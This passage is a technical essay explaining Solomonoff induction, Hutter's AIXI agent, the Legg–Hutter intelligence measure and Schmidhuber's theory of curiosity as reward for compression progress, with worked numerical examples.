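# Intelligence as prediction: Schmidhuber's compression theory, Hutter's AIXI, and whether self-improvement follows

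## Prediction, compression and the shortest program

Computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber have each built a general theory of intelligence on prediction. Both start from the idea that a system that finds a short description of its past experience has found regularities in it, and that those regularities help it predict what comes next. Hutter asks what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computation. His answer, AIXI, combines a universal method of prediction with planning, and he argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber proposes that a learner with a limited computer should receive a reward whenever it learns to compress its stored experience further, on the assumption that a better explanation of the past helps it predict the future.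 Separately, he designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite its own code.

No computer can run AIXI, so it matters whether a system we can build could come close to it. AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of programming language, and critics dispute how much this result means when any language can be chosen. A system might also predict very well but act badly, and getting better at prediction may not make it better at improving itself.

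The two theories developed close together, though AIXI began outside Schmidhuber's institute, IDSIA, near Lugano in Switzerland. Hutter (2000) set out the first version in April of that year in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which lists a Munich address for him. He presented the paper at IDSIA two days after posting it. By December he was working there, and a shorter account, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, came out as an IDSIA technical report. Schmidhuber (2003) adds in *The New AI* that his own Swiss research grant funded Hutter's proof of error bounds for universal prediction.

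### Why a predictor is a compressor

Suppose a sender transmits a sequence of symbols to a receiver, and both run the same predictor, which assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The sender can use short codewords for likely symbols and long ones for unlikely symbols, so that an event with probability p takes −log2 p bits. A fair coin toss takes one bit, an event with probability 1/8 takes three, and a certain event takes none. The receiver has computed the same probabilities, so it knows which code applies to each symbol and can decode the message.

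The formula comes from a limit on how many short codewords there can be. The receiver can tell where each codeword ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. In such a code, the sum of 2^−length over all codewords cannot exceed 1, which is Kraft's inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, a code with those lengths exists. Since probabilities sum to 1, the sender can therefore give a symbol with probability p a codeword of length −log2 p, rounded up. Hutter builds the code this way in his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Rounding matters little because the sender can treat the whole sequence as one long symbol and round once.

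Overconfidence increases code length, as ignorance does. Encoding 1,000 binary symbols takes 1,000 bits if the predictor gives each symbol probability 0.5. If it instead gives one symbol probability 0.9 at each step, encoding takes about 0.152 bits when that symbol occurs and 3.32 bits when it doesn't. The total is about 152 bits if the favoured symbol always occurs, and about 469 bits if it occurs nine times in ten, as the forecast implies it should. If it occurs only half the time, the total is about 1,737 bits, far more than with the 0.5 forecast.

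A compressor is also a predictor. If it stores a sequence in L bits, it has in effect assigned that sequence probability 2^−L, and its forecast for the next symbol is the one that adds the fewest bits. Schmidhuber's example in *Driven by Compression Progress* is Newton's law of gravity, which can be written as a short program. Anyone who knows the law can record the paths of many falling apples in few bits, because the law makes most of each path predictable.

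The receiver also needs the predictor, and a predictor that contained the whole sequence could "predict" it with a code of zero length. The total description length of the data is therefore the length of the code plus the length of the program that computes the probabilities.

### Kolmogorov complexity

If the compressed size of a string x includes the program that decompresses it, the natural measure of how much information x contains is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. This is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The program runs on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but the random number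 generally has no program shorter than one with all its digits written into it.

Most strings are like the random number. There are 2^n strings of n bits but at most 2^(n−10) programs at least ten bits shorter, so at most one string in 1,024 can be compressed by ten bits or more. Compression works in practice only because the data people care about are unlike most strings.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to compute the complexity of each whole number in turn and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This second program consists of a fixed part plus m itself, which takes roughly 2 log2 m bits to encode, or about 40 bits when m is one million. If the fixed part takes a few thousand bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, yet it prints a number that no program shorter than a million bits can print.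 The same contradiction arises for every large enough m, however long the fixed part is, so the supposed program cannot exist.

An algorithm can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually reaches K(x) and stays there, which makes K limit computable. But the algorithm gives no signal when it has reached K(x), because a shorter program may still be running, and no general test distinguishes a slow program from one that will never stop.

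The definition also depends on the machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem bounds this dependence. Machine U can run a program written for machine T if an interpreter for T is placed in front of it. So K on U is at most K on T plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. For two universal machines the argument works in both directions, so their values of K never differ by more than a constant.

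How reassuring this is depends on the size of the constant. Hutter suggests treating a machine as natural if some agreed reference machine has a small interpreter for it, say under 100,000 bits. A constant of that size is negligible for a lifetime of video, but it is so large relative to a 500-bit string that the choice of machine can set the string's complexity almost arbitrarily. Rathmanner and Hutter grant that for any string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They call this a philosophical nuisance, confined to machines designed for the purpose, but they also grant that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural machine. A bad choice of machine adds a bounded amount of error for a pure predictor, but an agent that acts on its predictions is less protected.

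The digits of pi show how far K departs from ordinary statistics. Each numeral makes up about a tenth of the digits computed so far, so a forecaster who works from frequencies will keep giving each a probability of about 0.1. At that rate, a million digits take 3.3 million bits to encode. A program that calculates pi, though, might take a couple of thousand bits in an ordinary programming language, plus about 30 bits to state how many digits to print. Hutter illustrates this with a quiz that lists the decimals up to ...39937 and asks for the next one. Anyone who recognises pi will answer 5 with near certainty. Failing to compress something therefore never proves it random, because there may be a short program that nobody has found.

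### Solomonoff's prior and its error bound

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, turned this measure of simplicity into a method of prediction in 1964. The Solomonoff prior, M(x), is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when coin flips supply its program. The flips spell out a particular program of n bits with probability 2^−n, so M(x) is the sum of 2^−n over all the programs that produce x, counting each program once and ignoring any surplus bits after it. The sum includes every explanation that fits the data, but each extra bit of length halves an explanation's weight. The shortest programs therefore dominate, and M(x) is roughly 2^−K(x).

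Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by Bayesian updating from this prior. The probability of a continuation is M of the extended string divided by M of the string so far. For example, only two programs might reproduce the data, one of 20 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 25 bits that prints a 0 next. The shorter program then has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability of a 1 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next symbol is a 0, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. Infinitely many programs reproduce real data, which is one way to see why M, like K, is incomputable.

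The same prior also works for data generated by a random process. Rathmanner and Hutter describe an equivalent form in which the candidates are computable probability distributions, each weighted by 2^−K, where K is its complexity. If one of these distributions, μ, generates the data, then M assigns any data at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ assigns them. Apart from a constant, compressing the data with M therefore takes at most K(μ) bits more than compressing them with knowledge of μ from the start, however long the data are.

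Solomonoff's error bound, which he published in 1978, follows from this. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to the next bit being 0 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square it. Then, again up to a constant,

expected sum of squared differences over all steps ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ).

If the true source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error over an infinite future is at most about 347. The forecast can therefore be off by 0.1 or more, in the root-mean-square sense, on at most about 34,700 steps. Since the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter called this the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. He also bounded the expected number of mistakes made by acting on the forecasts. If a forecaster who knows the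 source would make no mistakes, the Solomonoff predictor makes at most 2 · ln 2 · K(μ) expected mistakes, or about 1,386 for the same 1,000-bit source.

The guarantee limits the total error but doesn't specify when errors occur, so a source that changes its behaviour after a billion steps can cause new ones then. It also doesn't make noise predictable. For a fair coin, the probability M assigns to heads converges to 0.5, which is the correct value.

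The bound's main assumption is that some program computes the probabilities of the source. Schmidhuber defends this assumption by saying that we could not formally specify the environment without it. The data need not be independent or stationary, or ever repeat. The bound also assumes that the forecasts have no effect on what happens next. The more serious limitation is that the bound applies to a predictor nobody can run. Practical methods replace the universal machine with an ordinary compressor, and Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, concedes that the accuracy of such approximations is hard to assess and that most of the theorems no longer hold for them.

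### Levin search

A real computer can carry out a universal method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed solving them by running every program at once. Hutter introduces the idea with two algorithms. If it is unclear which is faster on a given problem, running both in parallel until either has the answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. With infinitely many programs the shares of time cannot be equal, so Levin search gives a program of n bits the fraction 2^−n of the time, half as much for every extra bit. It checks each program's output and discards wrong answers.

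In practice, the search runs in phases. In one version, which Hutter describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, phase i runs all programs shorter than i bits and gives a program of n bits 2^(i−n) steps, so a program gets twice as many steps in each phase as in the one before. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber states the rule as a limit on each program's share of the total time. If the search runs for T steps, no program may use more than its prior probability times T.

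If some program of n bits solves the problem in t steps, the search succeeds within about 2^n · t steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2^n does not depend on the size of the problem, so the search's running time grows at the same rate as the best program's, which is optimal by the usual standard of computer science. In this form the search is still mostly useless, because the factor is already about a billion for a 30-bit program, and programs that do anything interesting are much longer. The bound also suggests a computable relative of K, Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as a simple explanation.

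### Agents, environments and rewards

To describe systems that act as well as predict, both theories use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, and the environment, meaning whatever receives the action, returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The horizon is the number of future steps over which the agent adds up reward. Hutter defines the best policy for a known environment as the one with the highest expected total reward up to the horizon. The length of the horizon can change which action is best. For example, a chess player who counts only the next move will never sacrifice a piece. Weather forecasting is a special case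 in which the agent receives a reward for each correct forecast and its actions don't affect the weather.

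## Hutter's account: universal prediction joined to planning

### Intelligence as reward maximization

A Solomonoff predictor forecasts what comes next but doesn't choose actions. To get from prediction to intelligence, Hutter adds the pursuit of goals. He lists creativity, problem solving, learning, language and survival among the aspects of intelligence, and thinks it would be hard to write a formal definition that covered every aspect. But he argues that most of them, and perhaps all, can be described as maximizing some measure of success, so a theory of systems that maximize reward would cover them together. Except in special cases, however, a designer doesn't know in advance what environment the system will face or what will count as success there.

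With unlimited computing power, perfect chess is trivial, because the rules define every possible game and a program can search them all. That power would not be enough for driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has written down exactly what problem the computer would have to solve. Hutter offers AIXI as a way to write it down. Because he wants a definition, he aims for an agent that learns in as few cycles of interaction as possible and ignores how much computation each cycle takes.

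Shane Legg, then also at IDSIA, worked with Hutter on the reasons for using reward as the measure of success. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares testing a machine with testing an animal. An experimenter can't explain to a rat what it should do, so she gives it food when it does the right thing, and a machine may understand instructions no better than a rat does. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the reward can depend on winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a poor result can mean either that the agent couldn't solve the task or that it never found out what the task was. The approach also relies on the environment to issue the right rewards.

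### Planning in a known environment

Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head has probability 1/2, while none and two have probability 1/4 each, so the best policy is to guess one every time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads has probability 0.64 and becomes the best guess. The guesses don't affect later tosses, so a player who knows these probabilities can play optimally by considering one round at a time.

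Actions usually do have later effects. In another of their examples, an agent at a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb up for no reward. After climbing, it slides down and earns a reward sixteen times as large as resting would give at that moment. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs.

If the agent knows the probabilities of the environment's responses, it can find the best action by building a tree of possible futures. The tree branches on each action the agent could take, then on each observation and reward that could follow, and so on up to the horizon. The agent works backwards from the end, taking the probability-weighted average of future reward where the environment responds and the highest value where the agent chooses an action. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

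The steps have to alternate in this order because the agent sees each response before it acts again. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly naming the side a fair coin lands on. It earns 1 every time if it sees the coin land before answering, but only 0.5 on average if it has to answer before the toss. This part is standard decision theory, and Hutter does not claim it is new.

### The AIXI equation

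The agent doesn't have these probabilities in an unknown environment. Hutter's central idea is to replace them with the Solomonoff prior, extended so that the forecasts depend on the agent's actions. Each hypothesis is now a program q that reads the agent's actions one at a time and outputs an observation and a reward after each. A program of n bits has weight 2^−n, as before. The weighted sum of all these environments is the mixture environment, and AIXI is the agent that plans by expectimax in it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

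Written out, the action that AIXI takes in cycle k, with a horizon that ends at cycle m, is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q) }

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The parentheses after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from the right:

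- Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q) is the weight of one complete future. It counts every program that reproduces the whole history so far and would then answer the actions aₖ … aₘ with exactly these observations and rewards. A program that contradicts the history drops out of the sum, and this is how AIXI learns.
- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward the agent would collect in that future.
- Each Σ over an observation and reward adds up the possible responses of the environment, so that likelier responses count for more.
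- Each max selects the action with the best continuation, given everything the agent would have seen by then. The argmax at the front returns the action itself instead of its value.

The weights don't have to add up to 1, because dividing all of them by the same number leaves the best action unchanged. Each program is deterministic, but the mixture also covers random environments, just as the Solomonoff prior covers random sources.

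A policy's expected reward in the mixture equals the weighted average of its rewards in the separate environments. AIXI therefore follows the policy with the highest weighted average reward over all programs that fit its history, although no computer can calculate this average.

Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model because he expects the choice of universal machine to matter only slightly, though critics dispute this. A fixed lifetime works if someone knows how long the agent will run. Shrinking future rewards by a constant factor per step avoids the need for a lifetime but still sets a time scale. With a factor of 0.95, for example, the agent plans about 20 steps ahead. If the weight of a reward instead falls roughly with the square of the cycle number, the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. Hutter finds this natural, since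 people of age k seldom plan for more than the next k years, but he is uncomfortable with building any such limit into the theory. Removing the limit altogether is also a problem because, as Hutter notes in his course slides, immortal agents are lazy. If waiting always increases the eventual total reward, an agent without a deadline never stops waiting.

### How AIXI explores

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, L and R, and only two programs fit its history. One has 3 bits and the other has 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which correspond to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Lever L pays 0.5 per pull in both worlds. Lever R pays 0 in the 3-bit world and 1 in the 5-bit world. (Realistic programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the probabilities.)

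If the agent has a single step left, it should pull L, because R pays only 0.2 on average. Over m steps, always pulling L yields 0.5m and always pulling R yields 0.2m. But the agent can also try R once and then decide. With probability 0.8 it gets nothing and returns to L for the other m − 1 steps. With probability 0.2 it gets 1 and keeps pulling R to the end. The expected total is

0.8 · 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2 · m = 0.6m − 0.4,

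which is more than 0.5m once m exceeds 4. Over 100 steps, trying R first yields 59.6 on average and always pulling L yields 50.

Trying R lowers the expected reward on the first step by 0.3, but the result raises the expected reward on each later step from 0.5 to 0.6. With more than three later steps, the total gain exceeds this loss. The AIXI equation includes this gain without a separate reward for learning, because the agent chooses its second action after seeing the first reward.

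One pull of R settles which world the agent is in, after which the agent has no reason to explore further. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this behaviour with methods that add a bonus for novelty. The report comes mostly from Google DeepMind, and Hutter and Legg are among its authors. If a third lever yielded a reward of 0.4 in both worlds and displayed new random digits with each pull, a system with a large enough novelty bonus might pull it for ever. AIXI never would, because the digits can't help it choose between L and R.

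The horizon AIXI needs before it explores depends on the lengths of the programs. Trying R is worthwhile only if the number of steps left exceeds the odds against the world in which R yields reward, which are 4 to 1 here. Each extra bit in that world's program doubles the odds, so if the program had 13 bits instead of 5, AIXI would need more than 1,024 steps before it tried R. A different universal machine would change the program lengths, and therefore whether AIXI explores at all.

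### What Hutter proved about AIXI

By definition, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. This property, called Bayes-optimality, concerns an average over environments, so AIXI can still do badly in a particular one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note whenever the player answers yes. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player will say yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does so in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter consider a choice intelligent if it is the most likely to succeed given what the player knows.

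AIXI's forecasts become accurate over the actual history. In any computable environment, the expected sum of their squared errors over that history is finite, as it is for a Solomonoff predictor. But the history contains only the actions that the agent took, so its forecasts about other actions may still be wrong. In the lever example, an agent that always looks only three steps ahead will pull L forever, correctly predicting a reward of 0.5 each time and learning nothing about R.

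For the same reason, an agent can't have an error bound as good as the predictor's. Suppose one of 2^20 codes (about a million) earns a reward, and a wrong code reveals only that it is wrong. An agent that doesn't know the code may need nearly a million attempts. Solomonoff's bound allows a predictor only about 28 mistakes, apart from a constant, on a deterministic sequence with a complexity of 20 bits. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on the complexity of the environment alone. He adds that an agent can do better if its history contains information about the environment in any form, as when someone tells it the code.

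Hutter proves two more results in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. The first is that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average reward than AIXI, since every environment has a positive weight, but AIXI already has the highest average possible.

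With ten steps to go in the lever example, trying R first yields 4.5 in the 3-bit world and 10 in the 5-bit world, while always pulling L yields 5 in both. Switching to always pulling L would gain 0.5 in the 3-bit world and lose 5 in the 5-bit world. Hutter also shows that if a rival policy loses reward in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss multiplied by the first environment's weight divided by the second's. Here the limit is 5 · 0.2/0.8 = 1.25. He treats Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement, and always pulling L also meets it, because no policy beats it in the 3-bit world.

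His other result compares the agent with one that knows the true environment from the start. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per step approaches the best achievable average as the horizon grows. No policy is self-optimizing for all environments. Hutter's counterexample has two worlds in which the first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no first action is safe in both.

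The theorem therefore applies only if some policy is self-optimizing for the class of environments. In that case, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of the class is self-optimizing too. A policy's shortfall is the reward it misses compared with the best policy for the true environment. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted average shortfall, so in an environment with weight w, its shortfall is at most 1/w times the self-optimizing policy's weighted average shortfall. Since that average shrinks to zero per step, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall per step does too. But the factor 1/w can be very large. For a weight of 2^−20, it is about a million.

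The two lever worlds satisfy the condition, because trying R once loses at most 0.5 in reward however long the agent runs. Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next observation depends only on the last observation and the latest action, and some policy keeps returning to every possible situation, so no mistake is permanent. An agent with m steps can use about m^(2/3) of them for random actions (10,000 out of a million), estimate how the environment works, and then act on the estimate. The average shortfall per step then shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3), so a thousand times as many steps reduce it tenfold.

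This theorem doesn't directly cover AIXI, because AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including the heaven and hell worlds. Legg and Hutter nevertheless state that AIXI has been proven to converge to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. Hutter was more careful in his original exposition, where he presented universal optimality as a claim he expected to hold. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a later conjecture that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment. It also describes a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI expects endless punishment for departing from one fixed policy, and so may never explore.

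### The Legg–Hutter score

If one average over environments picks out the best agent, the same average can rank all the others. Legg and Hutter went through informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts, and distilled from them the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Their formal version, the Legg–Hutter score, is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, and μ ranges over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. Because the total is limited, the score needs no horizon or discount factor, and the environment determines how much early and late rewards count.

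There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward its use. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and continues with 58. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. An environment with very intricate behaviour is still easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

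*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decision making but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for doing so. The objection matters because weights chosen for another reason could reverse the ranking of two agents. Over ten steps, for example, trying R first beats always pulling L only if the 5-bit world has a probability above 1/11.

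The ranking looks sensible, at least for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit any regularity. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. A program that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations scores higher than either. If it also remembers the previous step, it can learn to alternate between two actions when alternating earns the reward, and if it plans two steps ahead, it will climb the playground slide. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory input, and they think some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as a human.

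AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. The score is the sum of a policy's rewards across environments, with each reward multiplied by its environment's weight. Given the same weights and rewards, AIXI follows the policy that maximizes this sum. For example, with only the two lever worlds, ten steps, and every payment divided by ten to keep the total within 1, trying R first scores 0.45/8 + 1/32 = 0.0875, and always pulling L scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078.

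Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equation. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent, because one must first accept that this average is what intelligence means.

### AIXI as the upper end of a scale

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues used the score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence. By artificial general intelligence they mean a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence for systems much further along, which outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. AIXI is the end point, which ever stronger systems could approach but never reach. They don't calculate scores for real systems, and couldn't, because the score is as incomputable as AIXI. They don't need an exact threshold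 for either level, only that superintelligence would score far higher than a human-level system. They expect real progress to be less even than the scale suggests, with systems far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

AIXI starts with only its prior and learns from everything that happens to it, while a present-day language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of data. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI should be compared with the model's architecture together with its training algorithm, counting the reward that each accumulates over a whole lifetime of learning. Comparing AIXI with the trained model requires giving AIXI the same training data first.

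Even then, a more specialized system may beat AIXI on some set of benchmarks. As the set grows towards all computable tasks, AIXI must eventually do better, because it maximizes average performance across all of them. Genewein and colleagues grant that this may be the wrong average for judging whether a system is useful in our world. Strictly limiting the average to tasks that people care about now or might care about later would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They suggest that one could instead keep all the tasks and give more weight to the relevant ones.

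## Schmidhuber's account: reward for learning to compress better

### Why build curiosity in

AIXI explores without a separate reward for learning. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber accepts that a universal agent would discover whether curiosity is useful in its environment. He then asks why anyone should build curiosity into an agent.

His answer concerns agents with limited computers. Proofs of optimality for universal methods usually ignore constant factors in running time, which can be huge, so a designer can't learn from them how best to use a machine that executes, say, ten trillion operations per second. The difficulty is greatest when external reward, which comes from the environment, is rare. A robot rewarded only for a finished chair will at first get nothing for almost everything it tries, so it can't use the rewards to work out which attempts were better. But every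 attempt also produces observations, from which the robot could learn how the parts move and fit together. Schmidhuber would give the agent intrinsic reward for this learning from the start, so that it doesn't have to use computation to discover that learning is useful.

Schmidhuber admits that his proposal assumes that, in realistic worlds, explaining past data better "can only help to better predict the future" and should also shorten the search for solutions to tasks set from outside. He leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm, though it clearly can, since an agent that studies a pattern of no practical use has less time for anything else. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he concedes that one can always design an environment in which curiosity lowers external reward, but argues that the real world seems "benign enough". Gravity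 is the same on Jupiter and Mars, mountains tend to stay where they are, and an agent can often reuse what it learned out of curiosity once a reward is at stake. He compares curiosity to a prior, a bias that helps where the world fits it, and suggests that someone might derive the exact conditions under which it raises external reward, though he doesn't do so himself.

### Storing, compressing, rewarding and acting

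The agent stores its whole history of actions, observations and rewards. A regularity discovered late may also explain old data, as the law of gravity explains the paths of apples that fell before anyone knew the law, and an agent that had discarded the old data could not check this. Schmidhuber argues that such storage is realistic even for people. He counts 10^10 neurons in the brain with 10^4 synapses each, and allows at most 6 bits per synapse. Half of that capacity would hold 3 × 10^14 bits, or 10^5 bits for every second of a 95-year life, which is about the data rate of a film at reasonable resolution. The estimate suggests that a brain has room for a complete record, but it is not evidence that brains keep one.

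A compressor tries to shorten this record. It could be a neural network that learns to predict some of the data from the rest. Such a network tends to form reusable internal codes for things that recur, such as daylight. Since the agent is involved in all its data, Schmidhuber expects a good compressor to form a code for the agent too, and he would call the agent self-aware whenever it uses that code.

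Each time the compressor learns to encode the history in fewer bits, the agent receives intrinsic reward in proportion to the number of bits saved. A reinforcement learner, which Schmidhuber calls the controller, chooses actions to maximize the expected total of this reward and any external reward. The controller lets the agent choose what data to collect next, as a scientist chooses experiments, whereas ordinary compression software takes its data as given.

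The design specifies a goal but not the algorithms for pursuing it. It can use any compressor that can improve and any reinforcement learner, with AIXI as the incomputable ideal.

### How to measure progress

Let h be the stored history and p a program that reproduces it exactly. *Driven by Compression Progress* measures the compressor's performance by the length of this program in bits:

C(p, h) = ℓ(p).

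The length includes both the predictor and the corrections for its errors. Shorter lengths are better, and the lower limit is essentially the Kolmogorov complexity of the history. The agent doesn't need to compute that limit, because the reward depends only on the lengths its own compressors achieve.

A second version, like Levin's measure, adds the logarithm of the running time τ:

Cτ(p, h) = ℓ(p) + log2 τ(p, h).

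Saving one bit now counts as much as halving the running time. If a new compressor saves 10 bits but takes 1,024 times as long, the two changes cancel out.

The intrinsic reward is the difference that learning makes. If p is the compressor before learning and p′ is the compressor afterwards,

r = C(p, h) − C(p′, h).

For example, a history of 1,000 bits might consist of an arbitrary 100-bit pattern repeated ten times. A compressor that hasn't learned the repetition stores all 1,000 bits. Once it has, it needs 100 bits for the pattern and perhaps another 100 for the instructions that repeat it, or 200 bits in total, so the agent earns a reward of 800. If the pattern then repeats ten more times, the agent can still describe the data briefly, but the reward is zero because the compressor already has the rule and doesn't improve.

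The formula applies both compressors to the same history h, as Schmidhuber insists it must. Suppose 300 bits of noise arrive while the compressor is learning the rule. The old compressor needed 1,000 bits for the old history, and the new one needs 500 for the longer history. Subtracting these figures would give a reward of 500, which understates the progress. The old compressor would need 1,300 bits for the longer history, so the correct reward is still 800. Comparing different data can also show progress where there is none. If a designer compared only the average number of bits needed for recent observations, an agent could appear to improve by walking from a busy street into a dark cellar, where any compressor needs few bits.

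### Two processes at once

Testing a compressor on the whole history takes time proportional to the history's length. The agent can't stop acting whenever a test is due, so Schmidhuber lets the controller and the compressor run separately.

At each step, the controller uses the history to choose an action and records the observation that follows. It then checks whether any intrinsic reward has arrived, counts the reward as zero if none has, and adjusts its policy. Meanwhile the compressor works in longer rounds:

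1. It keeps a copy of its current version and notes the history so far.
2. It measures how many bits this version needs for that history.
3. It trains on the history to produce a new version, which may or may not be better.
4. It measures the new version on the same history and sends the difference to the controller as reward.

This arrangement delays the reward. An agent might find an informative object at step 3,000, begin a round of compression at step 5,000 and finish at step 9,000. The reward then arrives 6,000 steps after the action that led to it, when the agent may be doing something unrelated. Schmidhuber concedes that this makes it much harder for the controller to learn which of its actions produced the reward. He suggests signalling to the controller when an evaluation begins, and moving some of the training and testing into periods of "sleep".

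Rewards also decline once the compressor has learned a pattern. An action that led to a large compression gain yesterday may yield nothing today, so a good controller has to predict the decline and move on in time. Schmidhuber notes that traditional reinforcement learning does not guarantee optimal behaviour in this situation. The agent can get more reward by acting to obtain new data or by looking in old data for regularities it missed.

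### Why darkness and noise earn nothing

An agent that sits in a dark room receives the same image at every step. Its compressor soon needs to store little more than one image and a count of the steps, and the count takes only about 20 bits for a million steps. The description is short, but further learning can't shorten it noticeably, so the reward falls to zero.

An observer watching a screen of white noise needs about a million bits to encode a million random bits, however much it learns, so the reward is again zero. Information theory usually measures how surprising an event is by the number of bits needed to encode it, and by that measure the noise is as surprising as data can be. Schmidhuber rejects that measure as a guide to what is interesting. For him, data are interesting only if they contain a regularity that the observer doesn't yet know but can learn. Whether data are interesting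 therefore depends on the observer's abilities. For example, the digits of pi are as boring as noise to a compressor that only counts how often each numeral occurs.

He illustrates the effect on behaviour with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains a source of noise. After opening a few of each, the controller needs only the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. The agent learns to go to places it has never visited, even though its reward comes entirely from data it already has.

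The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues proposed agents that act to make their predictions come true. They acknowledge the objection that such an agent should go into a dark room and stay there. The objection doesn't apply to Schmidhuber's design, because a dark room stops yielding reward as soon as the agent can predict it, so the agent does better by leaving.

### From prediction error to bets

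Schmidhuber built agents of this kind long before he wrote down the general formulas. In his 1990 design, one neural network predicted what the agent would observe next, and another, the controller, chose actions. The controller received intrinsic reward in proportion to the prediction error. An agent rewarded this way will collect data about what it can't yet predict. As the predictor learns, the errors shrink, the reward falls, and the agent turns to something else.

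This works only if the predictor improves wherever its errors are large. Schmidhuber pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) that it fails in a world with randomness. Errors on random events never go away, so the agent can be rewarded for seeking out those events forever. The same can happen without randomness, because a regularity too complex for the predictor also causes permanent errors. Even when the predictor could eventually master a difficult task, the reward would send the agent to that task first, although it would do better to start with easier ones.

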